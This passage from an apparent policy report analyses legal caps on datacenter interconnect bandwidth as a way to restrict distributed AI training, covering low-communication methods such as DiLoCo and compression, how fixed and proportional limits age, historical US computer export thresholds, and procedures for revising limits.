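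Their method divides the update into blocks of 4,096 entries and sends the 64 largest entries in each. Each entry sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, so a block takes 896 bits. At 32 bits per entry, the full block would take 131,072 bits. The researchers report the ratio, about 146, as their compression factor. Compared with the 16-bit gradients assumed in the traffic formula, the factor is about 73.

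They used the method to train a model of 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, with 30 local steps between exchanges. Each participant had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 80.6 and Llama 2 scored 84.3. Meta trained Llama 2, a 2023 model, on nearly twice as much text, and the two models' data and training recipes also differ. The comparison shows that the method can produce a competent large model, but not how much the compression reduced its quality.

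### The traffic formula with both savings

Local steps and compression each divide the required link rate:

rate = bits per parameter × (total ÷ active parameters) × useful operations per second ÷ (6 × tokens per batch × local steps × compression factor)

This is an average rate, so it applies when sites spread their transfers over time, as Streaming DiLoCo does. The next table applies it to Epoch AI's 10 GW design, which needs 240 Tbit/s on each link with full overlap.

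| Training method | Traffic reduction | Rate of each link |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | none | 240 Tbit/s |
| 100 local steps | 100 times | 2.4 Tbit/s |
| 100 local steps and 4-bit updates | 400 times | 0.6 Tbit/s |
| 100 local steps and 150-fold compression | 15,000 times | 16 Gbit/s |

The last figure is low enough for a good office internet connection, but it is probably an underestimate for this design. The 150-fold factor is close to the one for Covenant-72B, which is based on 32-bit updates. Starting from 16-bit updates doubles the result to about 33 Gbit/s.

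More sites raise the required bandwidth further. Covenant-72B's participants each downloaded every other participant's compressed update and added them up themselves, whereas sites in an ordinary ring add updates together as they pass them along. If 23 sites used Covenant-72B's method around a ring, each link would carry 11 updates in each direction and need about 360 Gbit/s. Sites could instead add the updates along the way and compress the partial sums again, but this would reduce accuracy somewhat further.

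Nobody has tested this combination at near that scale. Covenant-72B used strong compression with only 30 local steps, and Streaming DiLoCo used mild compression with 100 local steps. The 10 GW run would also use about 100,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B.

### The price of a slower link

A developer facing a strict cap can also increase the number of local steps until the traffic fits. Rahman built a simulator that models the resulting loss of efficiency as

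efficiency = 1 − α × log₁₀(local steps)

α falls as models grow and is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. At 50 local steps, a training run of that size loses about 9% of its computation. The runs that Rahman modeled lost between 2% and 10%.

If this formula holds, tightening a cap has little effect on a developer using DiLoCo. A cap ten times lower would make ordinary training about ten times slower, but the DiLoCo developer could respond with ten times as many local steps and lose another 5% of the original computation. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because sites that never communicated would train separate models. Rahman also fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, so its results for larger runs are uncertain.

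The simulator does suggest that an extremely low limit would still work. Rahman estimated the cheapest hardware that could perform 10²⁵ operations of training, about a quarter of the computation Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The hardware consists of small groups of chips, and each group has no more computing power than 16 H100s.

| Connection of each group | Estimated hardware cost |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | $12.9 million |
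| 100 Mbit/s | $30.7 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | $2.79 billion |

The first tenfold cut in bandwidth multiplies the cost by less than 2.5, and the second multiplies it by about 90. But a rate that suits 16 chips would be far too slow for a large site. At 10 Mbit/s, a 1 GW datacenter would need over a week to download Llama, and its text traffic with users would need a connection almost 6,000 times faster.

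Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo on their four-GPU prototype by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model across two machines, first with ordinary training and then with 500 local steps between synchronizations. DiLoCo cut traffic between the machines from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Ordinary training sent a steady 2 gigabytes per second, while DiLoCo left the link idle for long periods and sent occasional bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

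The monitor still detected the run easily, because the bursts were far above its threshold of 1 megabyte per second. As a hard limit, that threshold would have stretched each 16-gigabyte exchange to more than four hours. However, the experiment tested only basic DiLoCo, without the spreading or compression that later versions use. The threshold could also be very low because four GPUs serving text need only about 10 kilobytes per second. A whole site needs far more, so its threshold would have to be higher, which would leave much more room for training traffic.

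### Reinforcement learning and small updates

Most of the evidence on link rates comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored answers, is mostly inference, with relatively little conventional training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore doubt that limits on interconnection would prevent reinforcement learning.

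One way to divide reinforcement learning between two sites is for both to generate answers and train on them. The sites still have to exchange gradients, but less often. If the chips spend 80% of their time generating answers, each step takes five times as long as the training alone, so the link needs only a fifth of the data rate. However, reinforcement learning may use smaller batches than pretraining, which would cancel some of this saving.

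The sites can also specialize, with one writing answers and the other training, so that they have no gradients to exchange. The training site sends new versions of the model, and the other site sends back text. In the earlier Hugging Face example, successive versions of a one-terabyte model differed by about 20 gigabytes. Sending that much every five minutes takes a little over 0.5 Gbit/s. A 1 GW site writing answers would send back up to 59 Gbit/s of text, the same as if it were serving customers.

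This arrangement reverses the usual pattern, because the text is the larger flow and grows with the number of chips, while the model updates stay the same size. A link cap that let one site serve text through another would allow this kind of reinforcement learning to run at close to full speed. However, the training site has to process all the answers, so the legal limit on its size also limits the arrangement.

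Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular purpose, can need even less communication. A common method called LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. Instead of learning a full table of changes to a layer, it learns two narrow tables whose product gives the changes. Llama's main tables are 16,384 entries wide. If one narrow table has 16 columns and the other has 16 rows, a common choice, together they have about one five-hundredth as many entries as a square table of that width. The sites would then exchange about 1.6 gigabytes per step instead of 810, which would take 0.13 seconds at 100 Gbit/s.

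Fine-tuning is usually small enough to do at one site, so its low traffic seldom matters to a link cap. It would matter if developers could pretrain large models with similarly small updates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this possibility as a question for further research.

### Effects on fixed and proportional limits

The next table applies the methods to the two pairs of sites used throughout, assuming dense models, 100-day runs and the critical batch size. The Covenant-72B row uses the 73-fold compression factor. The last row gives the earlier estimate of users' text traffic for comparison.

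| Traffic | Two 100 MW sites | Two 1 GW sites |
|---|---|---|
| Training with an exchange at every step | 700 Gbit/s | 4,100 Gbit/s |
| Training with 100 local steps | 7 Gbit/s | 41 Gbit/s |
| Training with 100 local steps and 4-bit updates | 1.8 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
| Training with Covenant-72B's settings | 0.3 Gbit/s | 1.9 Gbit/s |
| Text traffic with users, at each site | 6 Gbit/s | 59 Gbit/s |

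With 100 local steps, a fixed limit of 100 Gbit/s would no longer slow the 1 GW pair. A proportional limit of 0.1 Gbit/s per megawatt allows 10 Gbit/s for the smaller pair and 100 Gbit/s for the larger, so it would slow neither. Local steps and compression divide the required rate by the same factor at every size, so the larger pair still needs about six times the rate of the smaller one. These methods therefore weaken both limits equally and give no reason to prefer either.

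Under a fixed limit of 100 Gbit/s, using 100 local steps raises the ceiling on joint training from the equivalent of a 50 MW site to about 5 GW. To lower that ceiling to 1 GW, a regulator would have to reduce the limit to 20 Gbit/s, or to about 0.9 Gbit/s if developers used Covenant-72B's settings. At 0.9 Gbit/s, importing the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's design would take about two weeks.

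A regulator could lower a proportional limit in the same way, but either kind of cap would soon interfere with ordinary use. Training with 100 local steps needs less traffic than the users of a 1 GW site do, so no single data rate, whether set per site or per megawatt, can obstruct training and still allow the users' traffic. The regulator would have to exempt users' traffic and inspect it, or limit when and in which direction data may flow.

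Limits on when datacenters can communicate constrain DiLoCo more than limits on the data rate. Suppose a fast connection between two 1 GW sites opens briefly once every 48 hours. With steps of about 18 seconds, each site would take 9,600 local steps between exchanges, almost five times the 2,000 in the longest interval that Douillard and colleagues tested. A 100-day run would have only about 50 exchanges. Extrapolating Rahman's formula far beyond the experiments it is based on gives a loss of about 20% of the computation for a 250-billion-parameter model. The true loss could be much greater, and finding out would require experiments with far more local steps.

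## How each form ages, and ways to update or combine them

A cap on link speed slows joint training by the ratio of the speed the training needs to the speed the law permits. That ratio can change even if the law doesn't, because larger training runs need faster links and better training methods can work with slower ones. As computing power grows, a fixed limit becomes more restrictive and a proportional limit becomes less so. Reducing the communication that training requires makes both limits less restrictive.

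### The drift calculation

For dense models that synchronize at every step, the required link rate depends on computing speed divided by batch size. If runs stay the same length, computing speed grows in proportion to total training compute. Batch size grows more slowly.

Training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Bergsma and colleagues cite earlier research showing that developers get the best model for a given amount of compute by increasing parameters and tokens roughly equally, so each grows as the square root of compute. The critical batch size grows as about the square root of the number of tokens, and therefore as the fourth root of compute. This gives

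required link rate ∝ compute ÷ compute^0.25 = compute^0.75

The square-root scaling of batch size comes from experiments, but Merrill and colleagues show how it could arise. If the critical batch size grows during a run as the square root of the tokens processed so far, the best constant batch size for the whole run is two-thirds of the final critical size, so it also grows as the square root of total tokens. Bergsma and colleagues estimate the exponent at 0.46 to 0.53, depending on which experiments they include. These estimates give a link-rate exponent between 0.74 and 0.77.

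Suppose a fixed limit and a proportional limit each make a joint run ten times slower today than it would be on an unrestricted link, and operators then make their sites 27 times faster. The required link rate grows about 12-fold. The fixed limit is now about 12 times tighter relative to that requirement, and the slowdown grows to about 120 times. The proportional limit rises 27-fold, so it is about 2.3 times looser relative to the requirement, and the slowdown falls to about 4.4 times.

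If developers also learn to train with a tenth of the communication, the required rate is only 1.2 times what it was at the start. The fixed limit then slows the run by a factor of 12, which is nearly its original effect. The proportional limit is 23 times looser and no longer slows the run.

However, the amount of training can grow even when the slowdown stays constant. Under the fixed limit in this example, the joint run is 23 times faster than at the start because the sites are so much faster. A lawmaker who wants to keep large runs below an absolute ceiling would still have to lower the limit.

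### How fast the limits drift

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At fivefold a year, the 27-fold increase takes about two years. Each year, a fixed limit becomes 3.3 times tighter and a proportional one 1.5 times looser. The 400-fold saving that Google DeepMind researchers measured for Streaming DiLoCo would offset about five years of the fixed limit's tightening.

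Some of the growth in compute has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year. If that continues, computing speed has to grow only 3.6 times a year, and a fixed limit becomes 2.4 times tighter each year instead of 3.3 times. The proportional limit still becomes 1.5 times looser. Epoch AI expects runs to reach a full year around 2029 and thinks longer ones are unlikely under current conditions, so this relief for operators under a fixed limit may be temporary.

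Individual sites are growing more slowly than training compute. The largest known AI datacenter, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. At that pace, the largest site would take more than four years to grow 27-fold.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Except in the last row, the run's computing speed grows 27-fold and its length stays the same. The fixed and proportional limits apply to each site's total traffic with other sites.

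| Assumption | Growth in required rate | Fixed limit | Proportional limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and data grow equally | 12 times | 12 times tighter | 2.3 times looser |
| Batch size stays the same | 27 times | 27 times tighter | unchanged |
| Batch size grows as the cube root of compute | 9 times | 9 times tighter | 3 times looser |
| Only the amount of data grows | 5.2 times | 5.2 times tighter | 5.2 times looser |
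| The ratio of total to active parameters also doubles | 24 times | 24 times tighter | 1.1 times looser |
| The run uses 54 sites instead of two, each the same size as before | 23 times | 23 times tighter | 23 times tighter |
| Sites and runs stop growing | none | unchanged | unchanged |

For a dense model trained on growing sites, a proportional limit loosens by the same factor as the batch size grows, because computing speed cancels out. How its strictness changes over time therefore depends on training methods, while for a fixed limit the change also depends on how fast companies expand their sites.

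Mixture-of-experts models complicate this because a higher ratio of total to active parameters increases traffic but may also let developers use larger batches. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* points out that if a model sends each token to eight of 256 experts, each expert processes about 3% of the batch. Very large batches therefore cause problems mainly for the parts of the model that process every token. If the batch grew enough to offset the extra parameters, the required rate would return to the value in the first row of the table.

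The last two rows matter most for a law that limits the size of sites. Once every large site has reached the legal maximum computing capacity, a proportional limit allows the same link rate at each of them, so it works as a fixed limit. If developers then need only a tenth as much communication between sites, both forms become ten times looser. If they respond to the size limit by using more sites, both forms become tighter. A size limit stated in megawatts also fixes the link rate that a per-megawatt cap allows at these sites, although more efficient chips would keep making the sites faster.

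Ordinary traffic grows too. If the sites in the first row served the same models as before, their text traffic with users would grow 27-fold. If they served models that had grown as fast as those in training, each token would take about five times as much computation, so text traffic would grow only about fivefold. In either case, a fixed limit would burden users more over time.

### Combining the two forms

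A law could apply whichever of the two limits is lower, for example by allowing 1 Gbit/s per megawatt up to a maximum of 100 Gbit/s. Two 10 MW sites would then train together 12 times slower than on an unrestricted link, compared with 1.2 times slower under the fixed limit alone. Two 5 GW sites would train 140 times slower, compared with 2.8 times slower under the proportional limit alone.

This rule is strict for sites of every size, so it also restricts their ordinary traffic. A 10 MW site would need 1.3 days to import the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's design, and a 5 GW site could not carry its users' text. Once sites grow past 100 MW, only the fixed part affects them, so the rule ages like a fixed limit. Techniques that reduce communication make both parts less restrictive.

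The opposite combination is a proportional limit with an exemption for small links, such as 0.1 Gbit/s per megawatt with the 10 Gbit/s minimum suggested earlier for university clusters. The exemption would also make enforcement cheaper, because inspectors would not have to measure the capacity of small sites with 10 Gbit/s connections.

The exemption is safe only while training needs much faster links than it allows. A 400-fold saving in communication would cut the 810-fold slowdown calculated earlier for 200 sites of 10 MW to about twofold, so the 2 GW run would go as fast as one at a 1 GW site. In practice it would probably do worse, because DiLoCo loses quality as the number of separate model copies grows. Nobody has tested it at this scale with 200 copies. The regulator could lower the exempt rate to 1 Gbit/s, but the small sites would then need almost two weeks to import the large model.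 Above 100 MW, the rule drifts as much as an ordinary proportional limit.

### Scheduled and recalculated limits

A scheduled limit changes by a set amount each year without any new decision. It gives operators time to plan, which matters because Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt datacenter takes about two years to build. It also keeps adjusting if a legislature is deadlocked or two governments have stopped negotiating.

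But errors in a schedule compound. Suppose lawmakers want to keep the slowdown constant and assume that developers find no new ways to reduce communication. The limit should rise about 180-fold in five years if compute grows fourfold a year, or about 830-fold if it grows sixfold a year. Even Epoch AI's fairly narrow range for past growth therefore gives limits that differ by a factor of 4.6. An unexpected improvement in training methods could cause a much larger error, and automatically raising the limit would make that error worse.

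The law could also specify the desired slowdown and have a technical body work out the data rate. For example, it might require that joint training take at least ten times as long as on an unrestricted link, and the body would recalculate the limit every year from current chips, batch sizes and training methods. This keeps the rule closest to its purpose. The table applies each type of limit to the earlier example, in which joint training is ten times slower at the start.

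| Type of limit | Slowdown after 27-fold growth | Slowdown with a tenfold communication saving as well |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 120 times | 12 times |
| Proportional | 4.4 times | none |
| Lower of the two | 120 times | 12 times |
| Proportional, with small links exempt (sites above the exemption) | 4.4 times | none |
| Fixed, with a scheduled 12-fold increase | 10 times | none |
| Recalculated for a tenfold slowdown | 10 times | 10 times if the technical body accounts for the saving, otherwise none |

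The limit the body calculates depends heavily on the training method it assumes. For two 1 GW sites, a tenfold slowdown requires a limit of about 410 Gbit/s if developers synchronize at every step, 4.1 Gbit/s if they take 100 local steps, and 0.19 Gbit/s if they use Covenant-72B's settings. The last two limits are far below the 59 Gbit/s that text traffic with users may need. Companies would have good reason to argue that developers synchronize at every step, since that gives the highest limit, and to keep their best methods secret.

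If Rahman's simulator is accurate and extra local steps reduce training efficiency only slightly, the body might find no practical limit on the data rate that achieves the target. It would then need the power to limit when data may flow, as well as how fast.

Even a perfectly maintained slowdown would permit better models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in about two years a training run slowed tenfold could produce a model as capable as one from an unrestricted run today, using the same hardware for the same length of time. Their draft treaty restricts research on training algorithms partly for this reason.

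### US computer export limits, 1992 to 2006

The United States has long experience revising a numerical limit on fast-changing hardware. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes US controls on exports of powerful computers, which buyers could use for weapons design as well as civilian work. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a license to export any computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By 2002 the limit for countries such as China and Russia was 190,000 MTOPS, having almost doubled every year on average.

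The government kept raising the limit because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1996 it set limits for these countries at 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. By 2004 most new desktop computers performed at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. When it raised the limit to 28,000 in 2000, the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) explained that computers that powerful were too widely available for a lower limit to remain realistic or enforceable. Buyers could also get around the limit by linking smaller machines, and a congressional committee found that users in China were doing so.

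Congress slowed the process without changing its direction. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before shipping computers above a certain speed to these countries, and four departments could object. The president could raise that threshold only after sending Congress a justification and waiting about 180 days. In July 1999, President Clinton sent Congress a plan to raise it from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS (Bureau of Export Administration, 1999). As the wait ended in early 2000, his administration announced another increase, to 12,500. That increase took effect in August, and about two weeks later he proposed 28,000. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days.

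The government took longer to change the unit of its export limits than to change the number. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls, but the government did not replace it until April 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old formula could overstate a computer's scientific capability by a factor of two because it counted short, simple operations that cheap processors had become very good at. The new one counted only calculations on longer numbers and gave three times as much weight to vector processors, which the government considered more important for national security.

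Officials considered alternatives, such as adding interconnect bandwidth to the formula, but rejected them because they were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. A proportional link cap could run into the same difficulty, since both its ratio and its unit of capacity can go out of date. Revising the 2006 formula also required an international agreement. In April 2005, the United States proposed its new limit to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls. The group accepted it that December, and the US rule followed four months later.

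GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), a review by Congress's audit agency, found that officials had not documented how they chose the new limit and had relied partly on a public list of self-reported supercomputer results. Under the new limit, 28 of the 29 computers that the government had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a license. The Commerce Department defended its review as thorough, and the Defense Department said that computing was changing too fast for it to assess every possible military use, as the law required. GAO replied that the president's report to Congress had not included this explanation or a request to change the requirement.

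A body that recalculated a link cap would face similar pressure. It should publish its assumptions and test results so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. The export limits are weaker evidence about whether governments can tighten a technical limit, because the main thresholds only went up. A link cap may have to come down as training methods improve, even while companies ask for more bandwidth for their users.

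### Who decides, and what happens if they disagree

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can change that threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, after consulting experts from the member states. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block a change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make changes. A company can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. A link cap could be similarly flexible, with a published rate for most sites and exceptions for some, with reasons given.

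The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set up an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, and a technical body to propose changes. The Council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In urgent cases, the body's director could immediately change the thresholds for training compute or the size of monitored clusters, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The draft is unclear about whether this emergency power covers the 25 Gbit/s figure in its definition of a cluster.

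US agencies can move quickly when the president delegates the decision to them. Within a year of President Biden's order, the Commerce Department had proposed raising the networking threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, and it wrote in the Federal Register that it expected to make further updates as technology advanced. The order's revocation ended the process before any change took effect.

| Procedure | Who decides | Time needed | Result of a disagreement |
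|---|---|---|---|
| US computer export limits, notification level | President, after reporting to Congress | 180 days, later 60 | The change takes effect unless Congress passes a law to stop it |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Three to six months after it adopts a change | Parliament or the Council can block the change, and the old number stays |
| Draft treaty, ordinary change | United States and China by consensus | No set period | The old number stays |
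| Draft treaty, urgent change | Director of the technical body | Immediate | The new number lapses after 30 days |

A 180-day wait before a new link cap applied would be too long in an emergency, because a developer could start and finish a 100-day training run in that time. The draft treaty's emergency power is fast enough, but a 30-day restriction covers less than a third of such a run. A developer could keep training at each site separately until the restriction lapsed, then resume joint training.

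A veto also affects the two governments unequally. If one side discovers how to train with much less communication, an outdated limit restricts its rival more, and the first side can keep that advantage by refusing any change. If one side has more users, it will want a higher limit and the other may refuse. The United States and Japan disagreed over a similar limit in 1993, when the United States raised the supercomputer limit in their bilateral agreement to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500, so the two main producers applied different limits.

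A treaty could reduce the value of a veto by changing what happens when the parties fail to agree. For example, the permitted rate could fall by half each year unless both sides approved a different figure, with a separate, inspected allowance for users' traffic and deliveries of finished models. A party that blocked every proposal would then face a stricter limit itself. Negotiators would still have to guess how fast the limit should fall, and a government that needed the bandwidth might leave the treaty.
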